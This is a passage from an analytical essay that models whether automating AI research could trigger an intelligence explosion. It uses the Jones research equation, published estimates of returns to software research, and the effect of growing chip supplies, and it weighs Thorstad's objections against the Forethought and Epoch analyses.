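- The chip production loop, which makes chips more numerous, needs robots that can do all the physical work as well.

Davidson and colleagues estimate how strong each loop would be if AI did all of the work in it. They extend r, the number of times output doubles when cumulative effort doubles, from software to all three loops. In a fully automated loop, r is the loop's strength with cumulative effort as the stock, because doubling cumulative effort multiplies the AI workforce by 2^r, and that workforce supplies the next year's effort.

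Davidson and colleagues put r at around 1 or slightly higher for software. For chip technology, they start with an r of about 5, because in recent decades each doubling of research inputs has come with about five doublings of computing power per dollar. Human thinking makes up perhaps 60% of those inputs, which brings r down to 3. Better chips also allow developers to train more capable AI, which might double r to 6. They then reduce r to about 4 because the easy improvements are running out, and lower it again in deference to experts who think today's chip technology is approaching its limits, but it remains "comfortably above 1".

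For chip production, the estimate of r starts at 1 because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories. It is higher if the robots also improve their own designs and lower if raw materials become harder to extract, though in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity.

| Loop | Estimate of r | Chance that it accelerates alone | Chance when combined with the loops above it | Delay |
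|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 1 | 50% | – | Shortest |
| Chip technology | Comfortably above 1 | 65% | 75% | Longer |
| Chip production | Above 1 | 80% | 90% | Longest |

These odds date from March 2025. Davidson and colleagues call them very rough, and the odds don't account for regulation or other human obstacles. For chip technology, the 65% chance that r exceeds 1 is surprisingly low given a best guess somewhere near 4, so they evidently put limited trust in that guess.

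The combined odds are higher because the r values of different loops add in Davidson and colleagues' model. Suppose r is 0.8 for software and 0.5 for chip technology. Neither loop accelerates alone. But when the effort in both has doubled, software is 1.74 times as good and chips are 1.41 times as good, so the AI workforce is 2.46 times as large, and growth speeds up. If the loops were independent, chances of 50% and 65% would give at least an 82% combined chance of acceleration, instead of 75%. But Davidson and colleagues expect the loops to succeed or fail together to some extent, for example because extra intelligence may turn out to help little with any kind of research.

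By these estimates, robots in factories would drive a stronger loop than AI researchers, because copying a machine does not get harder with each copy, while discoveries usually get harder to make. In their review, Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion for the economy as a whole. If machines could do everything that workers do, the exponent on capital would rise from one third to 1, and machines would multiply exponentially even if technology did not improve. If technology also improved, growth would be super-exponential. They are less certain about the effects of automating only research, which may not include a lasting acceleration.

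Scarce natural resources would weaken the copying loop a little. If land and raw materials account for 5% of income, output scales with the number of machines to the power 0.95, so doubling the machines raises output by 93%. Output would more than double if the machines also became 4% more productive with each doubling.

An opposing view is that accelerating growth in chips is a far harder condition to meet than accelerating growth in software. Its supporters can point out that AI has not visibly sped up chip production.

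The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the 80% assumes that robots already do all the work. That condition is far more demanding than automating research that people do on computers, though the chip production loop is probably stronger once closed. Suppose, for illustration, that over some period AI has a 90% chance of taking over all software research and robots have a 30% chance of taking over all of chip production. Multiplying by the chances of acceleration, 50% and 80%, gives 45% for software and 24% for chip production, so software is now the more likely to accelerate. The software loop also has a head start, since training a new model takes months and building a chip factory takes years.

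### Loops that feed one another

In practice, feedback loops interact. Better software helps chip designers, better chips help software researchers, and the income from both pays for more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) models the economy as a network in which research and automation in one sector raise the productivity of research in others. In this model, growth becomes super-exponential if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

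When several stocks build up separately, calculating their combined effect takes more than addition. Each pair of stocks needs its own elasticity, which is how much 1% more of one raises the yearly increase of another. These elasticities form a matrix, and growth accelerates if its dominant eigenvalue is above 1. This eigenvalue is the equivalent of strength for a single stock.

Two feedbacks that would each fade alone can produce accelerating growth together. In the capital example, capital affects its own increase with an elasticity of one third. Suppose technology affects its own increase with an elasticity of one half, a 1% improvement in technology raises investment by 1%, and 1% more capital, some of it computers that do research, raises yearly progress in technology by 0.4%. The combined system has an eigenvalue of about 1.05, so growth accelerates.

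Cunningham and colleagues apply the same condition to AI and reduce it to a sum of three terms, one for the software loop, one for the loop in which AI revenue pays for training compute and data, and one for the loop in which it pays for research compute. If the terms were 0.7, 0.15 and 0.18, the total would be 1.03, just enough for acceleration. If AI earned nothing, the total would be 0.7, which is too little. The revenue can come from a single company. They consider it self-evident that better models already bring AI companies money for more chips.

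Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. In it, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Chips and investment also grow in the simulation, so this is not a software intelligence explosion in the usual sense.

In the model that Davidson, Halperin and colleagues present in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, explosive growth requires little automation outside software. Whether it occurs depends on labour's share of income, how steeply returns to research diminish and the share of tasks that AI performs. If AI took over the same share of tasks in every sector, 13% would be enough. Automating a task in hardware research would contribute about ten times as much as automating one in final goods production, because returns to hardware research have diminished much more slowly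 than returns elsewhere.

The 13% threshold rests on the generous assumption that a large enough increase in the automated tasks can always make up for slow growth in the tasks that only people can do. Without that assumption, a few human jobs could hold back a vast AI workforce. Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks are important, but find that explosive growth remains possible if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. They also warn that an economy just past the threshold could take many decades to reach the singularity. The 13% therefore marks where acceleration begins in the model and doesn't indicate when any dramatic change would happen. The six-year figure comes from a calculation that leaves out bottlenecks, so it is more useful as an illustration of how loops reinforce one another than as a forecast.

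Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, condenses the balance into a single number, similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic:

R = χ × a / σ.

The gain a is how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research, and χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing and reaches the next system. The hardening σ is how much harder the improvement makes further progress. Suppose an improvement could raise research productivity by 3%, half of the gain survives, and further progress becomes 1.2% harder. Then R = χa/σ = 0.5 × 3 / 1.2 = 1.25, and the improvement's effects grow from one development cycle to the next. Burtsev calls χ "operational closure", but it can be high even if people do much of the work, as long as they don't delay it.

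In this model, doubling the staff or the chips speeds up progress but does not change R, so the speed of a company's progress does not show whether its loop is fading or already past the threshold. The delay does not affect R either, but it limits how fast a strong loop can go. At an R of 1.25, an extra gain takes at least three cycles to double, no matter how much work goes into each cycle.

Burtsev also extends the model to several companies that learn from one another through publications, hiring and shared tools. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.7 on their own, and each passes on enough to add 0.4 to the other. Their joint R is 1.1, so progress across the industry amplifies itself even though each company would correctly measure its own R as below 1.

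## When the software loop speeds up

Whether the software loop accelerates on its own depends on two opposing effects. Better AI does more research, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Most estimates of which effect is larger use an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe economy-wide productivity growth.

### The Jones equation

For AI software, the equation is

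dS/dt = θ × R^λ × S^(1−β).

Here S is software efficiency, dS/dt is how much it improves per year, and R is research effort (not the reproduction number in Burtsev's model). The constant θ only sets the units.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how the speed of progress depends on the number of researchers working at the same time. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. In practice, researchers duplicate some of each other's work, which economists call "stepping on toes", so λ is usually below 1. At λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast.

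The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by S, which gives the growth rate of software:

g = θ × R^λ × S^(−β).

If β were 0, a research team of constant size could keep software improving exponentially forever. With the same team and a β of 0.5, software's growth rate halves by the time it is four times as good.

Human researchers can therefore sustain steady growth only if their effort keeps increasing. For g to stay constant, R^λ has to rise as fast as S^β, so

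growth rate of S = (λ/β) × growth rate of R.

The returns to software R&D, r, equal λ/β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2. If research effort doubles every year, software then doubles 1.2 times a year, or once every ten months. If effort stops growing, software still improves, but each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before.

This matches the earlier description of r as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once, as long as effort grows at a steady rate. If a team of constant size doubles its cumulative effort by working for longer, there is no extra duplication of work and software doubles 1/β times, which in the example is twice instead of 1.2 times.

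### When AI does all the research

Once AI does all the research, the amount of research depends on how many AI researchers the chips can run and how good they are. R is then proportional to physical compute multiplied by S. With compute fixed, R is simply proportional to S, and the growth rate becomes

g ∝ S^λ × S^(−β) = S^(λ−β).

Each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). The growth rate therefore rises if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is above 1. If r is below 1, better software still leads to more research, but not enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find.

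The earlier toy model, in which AI researchers write papers, is a special case with λ = 1. If each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the last, r is 0.63 and progress slows. If it takes one and a half times as many, r is 1.71, and the model reaches a singularity eight months after full automation.

The next table uses λ = 0.6 and a first doubling time of six months. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

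| r | β | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Tenth doubling | Total time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 1.11 | 15 months | 100 months | None |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 6 months | 60 months | None |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.93 | 3.2 months | 45 months | After about 90 months |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.81 | 4 weeks | 28 months | After about 32 months |

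Near the threshold, the paths separate slowly. After two years, software has improved about 11-fold at r = 0.8, 16-fold at r = 1 and 23-fold at r = 1.2, even though only the last path leads to a singularity.

Steady exponential growth requires r to be exactly 1, which would be a remarkable coincidence. Eth and Davidson suggest that people might still keep growth close to exponential by restricting AI research when progress seems too fast and loosening the restrictions when it seems too slow, much as governments did with restrictions during the COVID pandemic.

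The value of r determines whether growth accelerates, and λ affects how sharply. With r still at 1.2, lowering λ from 0.6 to 0.3 delays the singularity from about 90 months to 176.

The letter r may stand for different quantities in different papers. Ord's results depend on the exponent 1 + λ − β, which is the loop's strength when software efficiency is the stock. This exponent and λ/β both have a threshold of 1, but away from the threshold they usually differ, so a value of one can't be used as a value of the other. When λ = 0.6 and λ/β = 2, for example, Ord's exponent is only 1.3.

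### How researchers estimate r

Nobody has yet observed a fully automated loop, so estimates of r are based on how human research has progressed. The quickest method is the steady-growth formula, which divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort.

In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho applied this method and several more careful ones to different kinds of software. In computer vision, the training efficiency of image-recognition systems doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. They measured effort by the number of people publishing papers in the field, which doubled about every 13 months. Dividing 13 by 9 gives an r of roughly 1.45.

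The quick method can be badly wrong. Erdil and colleagues had unusually good data for the chess program Stockfish, with 255 measurements of its strength and a daily count of the tests its developers ran. Efficiency grew 55% a year and testing grew 23%, so the quick method gives an r of 2.4. But when they fitted the whole equation to the data, allowing for random jumps in progress, they got 0.83. One likely reason for the gap is that Stockfish would have kept improving for a while even if testing had not grown, and the quick method counts that improvement as a result of the growth in testing. Deep learning was also a young field in 2012, so estimates for AI could be too high for the same reason.

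Eth and Davidson start from the computer-vision result and adjust it. Training efficiency leaves out techniques, such as fine-tuning, that improve a model after its main training, and these might raise r by up to a factor of two. New abilities might raise it by another factor of two. Their best guess is that r is about 1 to 4 for recent AI software, which they reduce to about 0.5 to 2 for a loop with a fixed number of chips.

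In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Forethought's Davidson and Houlden make similar adjustments one at a time:

- They start with 1.4 for computer vision.
- Greater capabilities double this to 2.8.
- Improvements after the main training raise it to about 4.
- Fixed compute for experiments lowers it to about 3.
- Researchers with a fixed number of chips also can't pick the easy improvements that appear at each new scale of hardware, which lowers it to 1.7.
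- Progress before full automation will use up more of the good ideas, which leaves 1.2.

They use a range from a third to three times this value, and estimate a 60% or so chance that software progress initially accelerates.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI (2025) tried two measures of research effort. Using counts of published papers, they got central estimates of r above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models, with the highest for language models. The second measure used OpenAI's spending on compute, which grew about 3.7× a year from 2022 to 2025, and its staff, which grew about 2.3× a year. If compute gets two thirds of the weight, effort grew about 3.2× a year. Software efficiency grew about 3× a year, so r comes to 0.96. It would be about a third of that if AI labour grew while compute for experiments stayed fixed.

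| Source | Domain | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess program Stockfish | 0.83 | Standard error of 0.15 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, efficiency in using data | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Programs that solve logic puzzles (SAT solvers) | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
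| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming, a kind of optimisation | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software, with chips still increasing | – | About 1–4 |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software, with chips fixed | – | About 0.5–2 |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software at full automation, with chips fixed | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | OpenAI, with chips still increasing | 0.96 | – |

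Except for the chess figure, the ranges in the Erdil and colleagues rows are 90% intervals, while those in the Forethought rows are judgments. The estimates by Erdil and colleagues are now mainly of historical interest because none covers language models, but the later Forethought figures still build on their computer vision result. Tadepalli's 2026 estimate of the returns for efficiency alone is also close to the threshold, at 1.07.

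### Why the estimates scatter around 1

AI software and the effort that goes into it have both grown several-fold a year. Because r is the ratio of these two similar growth rates, an error in either can easily move it across the threshold. If effort grows 3.2× a year, the figure for OpenAI, then published estimates of software progress, which run from about 1.5× to 10× a year, would put r anywhere from 0.35 to 2.

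Effort is also hard to measure. A count of researchers at a few leading companies grows much faster than a count of everyone whose ideas those companies use. The Transformer, for instance, relies on residual connections, an idea with roots in computer vision. If the relevant effort grew only 2× a year, a 3× gain in efficiency would imply an r of 1.6. But a count of people leaves out the growing amount of research that AI does, which makes r look too high.

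The estimate also depends on what counts as a doubling of software. Davidson and Houlden count an improvement as one doubling if it helps AI research as much as running twice as many copies of the same AI. They assume that each doubling of training efficiency is worth two of these doublings, but small machine-learning experiments suggest 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. With the rest of their calculation unchanged, using 1.7 would lower their central estimate of r to about 1.0, which is the threshold, while using 2.5 would raise it to about 1.5.

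The estimates also depend on the choice of prior, the assumption about r before seeing the data. This matters because, outside chess, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress for each kind of software, which is effectively one data point. They used a very broad prior, with a median of exactly 1 and a 90% range from 0.03 to 37.5. It pulls estimates towards 1, but only modestly, since the result for SAT solvers was still 3.5.

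These results come from different fields and use different definitions, so averaging them would not give a reliable value of r. They make an r above 1 plausible but do not rule out an r below 1.

### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad thinks advocates of an intelligence explosion have not supported their assumptions about growth. He considers sustained, extremely rapid growth in intelligence an extraordinary claim that needs strong evidence, and he argues that experience with research is evidence against such growth.

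Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The easy fish go first, and the rest are deeper and harder to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. From 1971 to 1991, rich countries increased spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. AI systems doing research may be faster or have better memories than people, but Thorstad argues that they would also find progress getting harder, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves.

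People who think an explosion is possible can accept nearly all of this. The Jones equation already includes the growing difficulty of research as β, and Thorstad acknowledges that many models of an explosion do the same. The condition for acceleration is that β is smaller than λ, so β need not be zero.

Computer chips show that r can be far above 1 even in a field where ideas are clearly getting harder to find. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) found that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Yet from 1971 to 2014, density doubled about 21 times, assuming it doubled every two years, while the number of researchers doubled only a little more than four times. That makes r about 5. Chips did not set off an explosion, because the added researchers did not come from better chips.

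Thorstad also argues that even a slight decline in research productivity becomes large over many rounds of self-improvement. This is true, but the AI workforce also grows over those rounds. At λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, a thousandfold improvement in software makes a given amount of effort yield 32 times less growth, but the larger AI workforce raises growth by a factor of 63, so the growth rate doubles. Compounding would favour Thorstad's conclusion only if β exceeded λ, or came to exceed it as software improved.

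Thorstad's argument is stronger when he asks how long favourable conditions would last. The philosopher David Chalmers had argued that greater intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers pointed out that the computing pioneer Alan Turing was only slightly better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had found the easy ideas, and that it is no evidence about later growth. Estimates of r for AI have a similar weakness. They rest on a decade or so of research, mostly by humans, and r has to fall to zero by the time software reaches its physical limits.

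Eth and Davidson doubt that those limits are close to human ability. Humans were just the first species on Earth that could do science, and there is no sign that they are the most intelligent species possible. Training the first AI able to replace human researchers will also probably take far more computation than a human brain performs before adulthood, which suggests a lot of room for improvement. These are good reasons to expect further progress, but they don't show that r will stay above 1 for most of the way to those limits.

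In Davidson and Houlden's model, r falls by the same amount with each doubling of software until it reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the limit. Under their central estimate of the total number of doublings, training efficiency has by then improved about 70-fold, and progress is only around 30% faster than at the start. A starting r of 1.2 therefore produces a mild acceleration in this model, far short of the sustained explosion that Thorstad criticises. A much larger acceleration would require r to start higher or fall more slowly.

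Thorstad's last major point is that intelligence may grow much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors in the best chips grew 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power produced at best linear gains in performance. If intelligence responds this weakly, exponential growth in intelligence would require the underlying technology to grow faster than exponentially.

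An explosion defined by r does not require intelligence to grow in proportion to software, because running more AI researchers also counts. Davidson and Houlden estimate that r is about 1 to 2 even if better software only lets existing AI run on less compute. But that estimate leaves out their three downward adjustments for fixed chips and for ideas already used up, and applying them would lower it to roughly 0.3 to 0.6. Their case for an r above 1 therefore depends on greater ability being worth much more than extra copies, and Thorstad is right to ask for evidence of that.

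How much evidence is enough depends on the claim. Eth and Davidson call an explosion "at least decently likely" and say their argument is far from a proof. Their claim is much more modest than the singularity hypothesis, which requires sustained growth. The estimates of r make a period of acceleration a serious possibility, but they don't establish the singularity hypothesis, and Thorstad's objection to it stands.

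### Extrapolating from slow-growing economies

Economists developed the Jones equation for economies in which research effort and productivity grow by a few percent a year. Between 1948 and 2014, research effort in the United States grew by about 5% a year and productivity by 1.4%, so productivity rose only about 2.5-fold in 66 years. A software explosion could involve a thousandfold change within a few years.

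Even the American data give the equation limited support. Effort and productivity both rose so smoothly that Erdil and colleagues could not separate the effect of more researchers from the effect of harder ideas. For this purpose, the 66 years of data amounted to about three independent observations. The team could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that additional researchers made no difference. If λ is above zero, their estimate of r is fairly precise, at 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06. With AI, too, researchers might eventually measure r well and still know little about λ, and therefore about how sharply growth would accelerate.

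Cause and effect are hard to separate as well. The equation treats progress as the result of effort, but companies also hire people and buy chips because a field looks promising. Erdil and colleagues found clear statistical evidence that more testing went with faster progress in Stockfish, but they could not correct for the possibility that good prospects had attracted more testing.

Eth and Davidson offer some support for using the equation over a wider range. If researchers find the easiest ideas first and each idea improves software by a certain percentage, then each doubling of cumulative effort would plausibly produce a fairly constant number of doublings in software. The costs of transistors and solar panels have followed a similar pattern over decades and several orders of magnitude. However, those cost curves track how many units manufacturers have produced, and companies can learn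 from production in ways that have little to do with research.

The equation is least trustworthy when the AI workforce grows very quickly. At λ = 0.6, a million times as much research effort would immediately make progress about 4,000 times as fast, however long each experiment takes. The equation also includes no delay between finding an improvement and using it. At r = 2 in the earlier example, the twentieth doubling takes three and a half days, but training a new model takes months today. Ord points out that a singularity would require this delay to shrink rapidly towards zero. The singularity dates of 90 and 32 months are therefore much less reliable than the prediction that the first few doublings get shorter when r is above 1.

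## Why exponential growth in effective compute is not enough

The singularity dates above assume that the number of chips stays fixed once AI does all the research. In reality the number would keep growing. In their report for Forethought, Eth and Davidson doubt that hardware would stay constant after full automation, and infer that "an intelligence explosion may be even more likely" than their analysis implies.

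A short argument seems to show that such remarks are mistaken, because exponential growth in chips, however fast, has no effect on the likelihood of a software intelligence explosion. This conclusion is nearly right, but one step in the argument is wrong.

### Adding growth rates

Let g_C, g_S and g_E be the growth rates of physical compute, software efficiency and effective compute, each expressed as the natural logarithm of the yearly factor. The argument has six steps:

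1. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency.
2. When two quantities are multiplied, their growth rates add, so g_E = g_C + g_S.
3. A software intelligence explosion requires g_E to keep rising.
4. If chips grow exponentially, g_C is constant.
5. So g_E can rise only if g_S rises.
6. Physical compute does not appear in that condition, so exponential growth in chips makes an explosion no more likely.

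Suppose chips grow 2.5× a year and software 4×, so effective compute grows 10× a year. If neither rate changes, effective compute doubles every 3.6 months in both the first year and the tenth. If chips grew 5× a year instead, effective compute would grow 20× a year and double every 2.8 months, but that doubling time would also stay constant.

Exponential growth in the stock of chips doesn't determine whether there is an explosion. If software would grow super-exponentially on a fixed stock of chips, there is an explosion without extra chips. If software grows only exponentially, adding chips at an exponential rate still gives only exponential growth in effective compute, because the product of two exponentials is another exponential.

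The first five steps are sound. They show why past growth in effective compute, though fast, is not a sign that an explosion has begun. They also allow hardware to contribute in one way, if chips themselves grow super-exponentially. That would take a feedback loop through chip design or production, and the explosion would no longer be one of software alone.

Eth and Davidson's remark is about "an intelligence explosion", which is broader than "a software intelligence explosion". The software kind holds hardware constant by definition, so later growth in hardware can't change whether the conditions for it hold. The broader kind can also be driven by the chip loops, which Forethought thinks might produce an explosion even if the software loop is too weak. The remark is correct when read as being about the broader kind. It would be wrong only if it meant that ordinary, steady growth in chips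 helps cause a software intelligence explosion.

### Software progress depends on chips

Even that narrower claim needs a more careful argument than step 6. Physical compute does not appear in the condition in step 5, but g_S might still depend on it. Once the researchers are AI systems, g_S does depend on it, because each additional chip can run more of them.

Ord writes this dependence into the research equation by setting AI labour equal to compute multiplied by efficiency. Ord then treats compute as constant, on the assumption that it grows much more slowly than software. Without that simplification, the growth rate of software is

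g_S ∝ C^λ × S^(λ−β),

where C is physical compute. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives the proportional rate at which g_S itself changes:

λ × g_C + (λ − β) × g_S.

The first term is positive whenever the stock of chips is growing. The second term is the loop's contribution, and its sign depends on whether r = λ/β is above or below 1.

If r is above 1, both terms are positive. Software would accelerate even without new chips, so new chips only bring the acceleration forward. In the earlier example with λ = 0.6 and r = 1.2, the singularity came about 90 months after full automation. With the same starting speed and chips growing 2.5× a year, it comes after about 36 months. At r = 2, chip growth shortens the time from 32 months to about 20.

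If r is exactly 1, the second term is zero, so the outcome depends on the first. Software would grow exponentially on a fixed stock of chips. If chips instead grow 2.5× a year and λ = 0.6, software's growth rate keeps doubling every 15 months. Exponential growth in chips therefore makes software growth super-exponential in this case, which is impossible according to the dilemma. Software follows a double exponential, an exponential whose exponent also grows exponentially. Ord shows that this kind of growth overtakes every ordinary exponential but does not reach infinity in finite time.

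This is a real counterexample, though a narrow one, since nobody has a reason to expect r to be exactly 1.

If r is below 1, the two terms pull in opposite directions. Growth in chips pushes g_S up, and the increasing difficulty of finding ideas pulls it down, more strongly the faster software is growing. The two balance when

g_S = g_C × r / (1 − r),

and effective compute then grows at the rate g_C / (1 − r).

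The second formula is the sum of a series. A 1% increase in chips raises effective compute by 1% directly. The larger AI workforce eventually improves software by r%. That improvement enlarges the workforce again, which improves software by a further r²%, and so on. When r is below 1, the series 1 + r + r² + … adds up to 1/(1 − r).

Progress would fade if chips were fixed, but with chips growing, it settles at a constant growth rate. Since the growth rate stops rising, there is no explosion, and the original argument's conclusion holds for every r below 1. But the constant rate can be extremely high. The table assumes that chips grow 2.5× a year.

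| r | Eventual growth of software | Eventual growth of effective compute | Time for effective compute to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5× a year | About 6× a year | 45 months |
| 0.8 | 39× a year | 98× a year | 18 months |
| 0.9 | 3,800× a year | 9,500× a year | 9 months |

At r = 0.5, effective compute eventually grows more slowly than 10× a year, the usual estimate in 2025, even though AI does all the research. At r = 0.9, it grows ten times as fast as the stock of chips on a logarithmic scale, the same pace as in the earlier test case of a tenfold speed-up. The results also depend heavily on how fast the stock of chips grows. If the relevant stock grew 5× a year, as training compute has, an r of 0.8 would give about 3,100× a year instead of 98×.

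### Years of acceleration without an explosion

Growth can take a long time to settle at these rates. With λ = 0.6 and chips growing 2.5× a year, the gap between g_S and its final value halves about every 15 months once g_S is close to that value, whatever r is. The next table assumes software is growing 4× a year at the moment of full automation, so effective compute starts out growing 10× a year. Each entry is the instantaneous pace, expressed as a yearly factor.

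| Years after full automation | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 | r = 0.9 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10× | 10× | 10× | 10× |
| 1 | 7.8× | 16× | 21× | 28× |
| 2 | 7.0× | 27× | 56× | 160× |
| 3 | 6.7× | 41× | 170× | 3,400× |
| 5 | 6.4× | 69× | 1,300× | 6 billion× |
| 10 | 6.3× | 95× | 8,100× | Astronomical |

At r = 0.8 and r = 0.9, growth speeds up for the whole decade. Someone who watched only the first few years would see each doubling take less time than the one before, as in an explosion. But only the growth in the last column is super-exponential in the long run.

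The long run would probably never arrive. Forethought estimates that software could raise effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits. At r = 0.9, software would gain all 13 orders of magnitude in less than seven years, while its growth rate was still rising. In practice, r would fall as software approached the limits, so growth would start to slow earlier. A definition based on what happens as technology improves without limit would therefore classify this path by a stage it never reaches.

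Software progress accelerates only if it starts below its eventual pace. If software starts out growing 4× a year, that requires an r above about 0.6. Eth and Davidson guess that full automation might quickly cut the doubling time of software to a month or two. From a doubling time of two months, software progress would accelerate further only if r were above about 0.82, and from one month only if r were above about 0.9. Below those values, growth would jump when AI took over the research and then slow down towards its long-run rate. At r = 0.9, software that started out doubling every month would already be growing at almost exactly its final pace, so effective compute would grow roughly 10,000× a year from the first month and hardly accelerate after that.

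Ord thinks a similar path is plausible, but for a different reason. As AI takes over more of the research, each cycle of the feedback loop gets shorter and the growth rate rises. But some steps have a minimum duration, so once the loop can't get any shorter, progress settles into a faster exponential before it finally levels off. A temporary acceleration that ends in very fast exponential growth therefore doesn't depend on the details of the Jones equation.

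### More experiments, and loops that are nearly strong enough

Critics of the six-step argument object that more chips obviously help. With more compute, researchers can run more experiments and so have a better chance of finding good algorithms. They can also run larger experiments, which may reveal algorithms that are useful only at scale.

There is good evidence for the second part of this objection. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes some small tests and a review of past research. It found that the largest algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, so researchers could not have just developed them on small models and then scaled them up.

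But if software progress relies on ever larger experiments, software is less able to sustain its own progress when the number of chips is fixed. The objection is therefore a reason to expect faster progress while chips are growing, but also to doubt that a software explosion is possible. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts that scale-dependent algorithms count against an explosion, but he expects the effect to be small, given how often AI companies probably measure their algorithmic progress.

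In Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, r falls from 0.96 to 0.32 if chips are fixed, because better software then raises only the labour third of research effort. If chips grow 2.5× a year, research effort grows at the rate g_C + g_S/3. Software growth then settles at about 3.6× a year and effective compute growth at about 9×, close to the pace of 2025. Progress remains rapid because of the new chips, even though the feedback loop is far too weak to cause an explosion. If labour is an even poorer substitute for experiments, as in one case in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), an explosion on fixed chips becomes very unlikely.

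Some critics extend the chain to hardware, arguing that more experiments lead to better algorithms, which help companies build more chips, which allow more experiments. The reply is that this is the much slower chip production loop, and people worry about a software explosion largely because it could happen at the speed of software. Tadepalli holds compute fixed for a similar reason, arguing that it is unlikely to be part of the feedback loop over the short periods people worry about. These are fair reasons to ignore chips that AI helps to produce, but they don't justify ignoring the growth that would happen without AI's help, which at 2.5× a year multiplies the stock of chips by about 100 in five years.

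In the Jones equation, more chips speed up software progress but leave r unchanged, so a loop with an r of 0.9 stays below the threshold however many chips it has. This contradicts another objection, that plentiful chips would let a weak loop cross the threshold because the software could then be less efficient at improving itself.

The objection is stronger if it concerns the period before full automation. Developers can reach full automation by adding chips or by improving software. If more of the progress came from chips, developers would have used up fewer of the good software ideas by then, and r would start closer to Davidson and Houlden's earlier figure of 1.7 than to their final 1.2. If r is near the threshold, this difference could decide whether software progress accelerates on its own. Growth in chips can therefore make a software intelligence explosion more likely by raising the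 starting value of r, but not by adding a constant to the growth rate afterwards.

### How much growing chips add in a single year

The long-run formulas are of limited use for the first year after full automation, when most of the change might happen. Davidson and Houlden's main simulation holds compute constant from full automation onward, so it leaves out any contribution from new chips.

A cautious way to add growth in chips back in is to count only its direct effect. Suppose software alone would produce as much progress in one year as the old pace would in four. If growth in chips had supplied half of the old progress and continued as before, it would add another half a year of progress, for a total of four and a half years.

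This ignores the extra research that the chips make possible. At r = 0.5, each doubling of chips eventually doubles software too, so the addition would be closer to a full year.

The interaction is stronger when r is at or above 1. Additional chips would then make the explosion faster, though not much bigger. Three times as many chips might make research two or three times as fast, so that ten years of progress took six months instead of twelve. But progress slows quickly once r has fallen well below 1, so the total for the year might rise only from ten years of progress to eleven.

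### Explosive growth and dangerously fast growth

The growth-rate definition does not count growth of 9,500× a year as an explosion, however long it lasts, just as it does not count the tenfold speed-up. One could take this as proof that the definition is wrong.

People usually make exponential growth seem harmless by choosing a slow example. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) used a savings account in an older blog post about the singularity, but went on to ask whether a much faster exponential would be different. Its best historical comparison was computing power, which had grown about 60% a year for several decades and improved roughly ten-billion-fold without fundamentally changing human existence. The same improvement takes five years at 98× a year, and two and a half at 9,500×. People had half a century to adapt to the original improvement, so the history of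 computing is not very reassuring about growth at those speeds.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration that compresses advances that would otherwise take years into months or less. Against a baseline of 10× a year, growth of 9,500× a year delivers about four years of progress every year, or one year's worth every three months. That arguably qualifies, even if the pace never increases again. Growth of 98× a year is only about twice the baseline pace and probably falls short, although Anthropic sets its threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" at roughly a doubling of the pace of progress.

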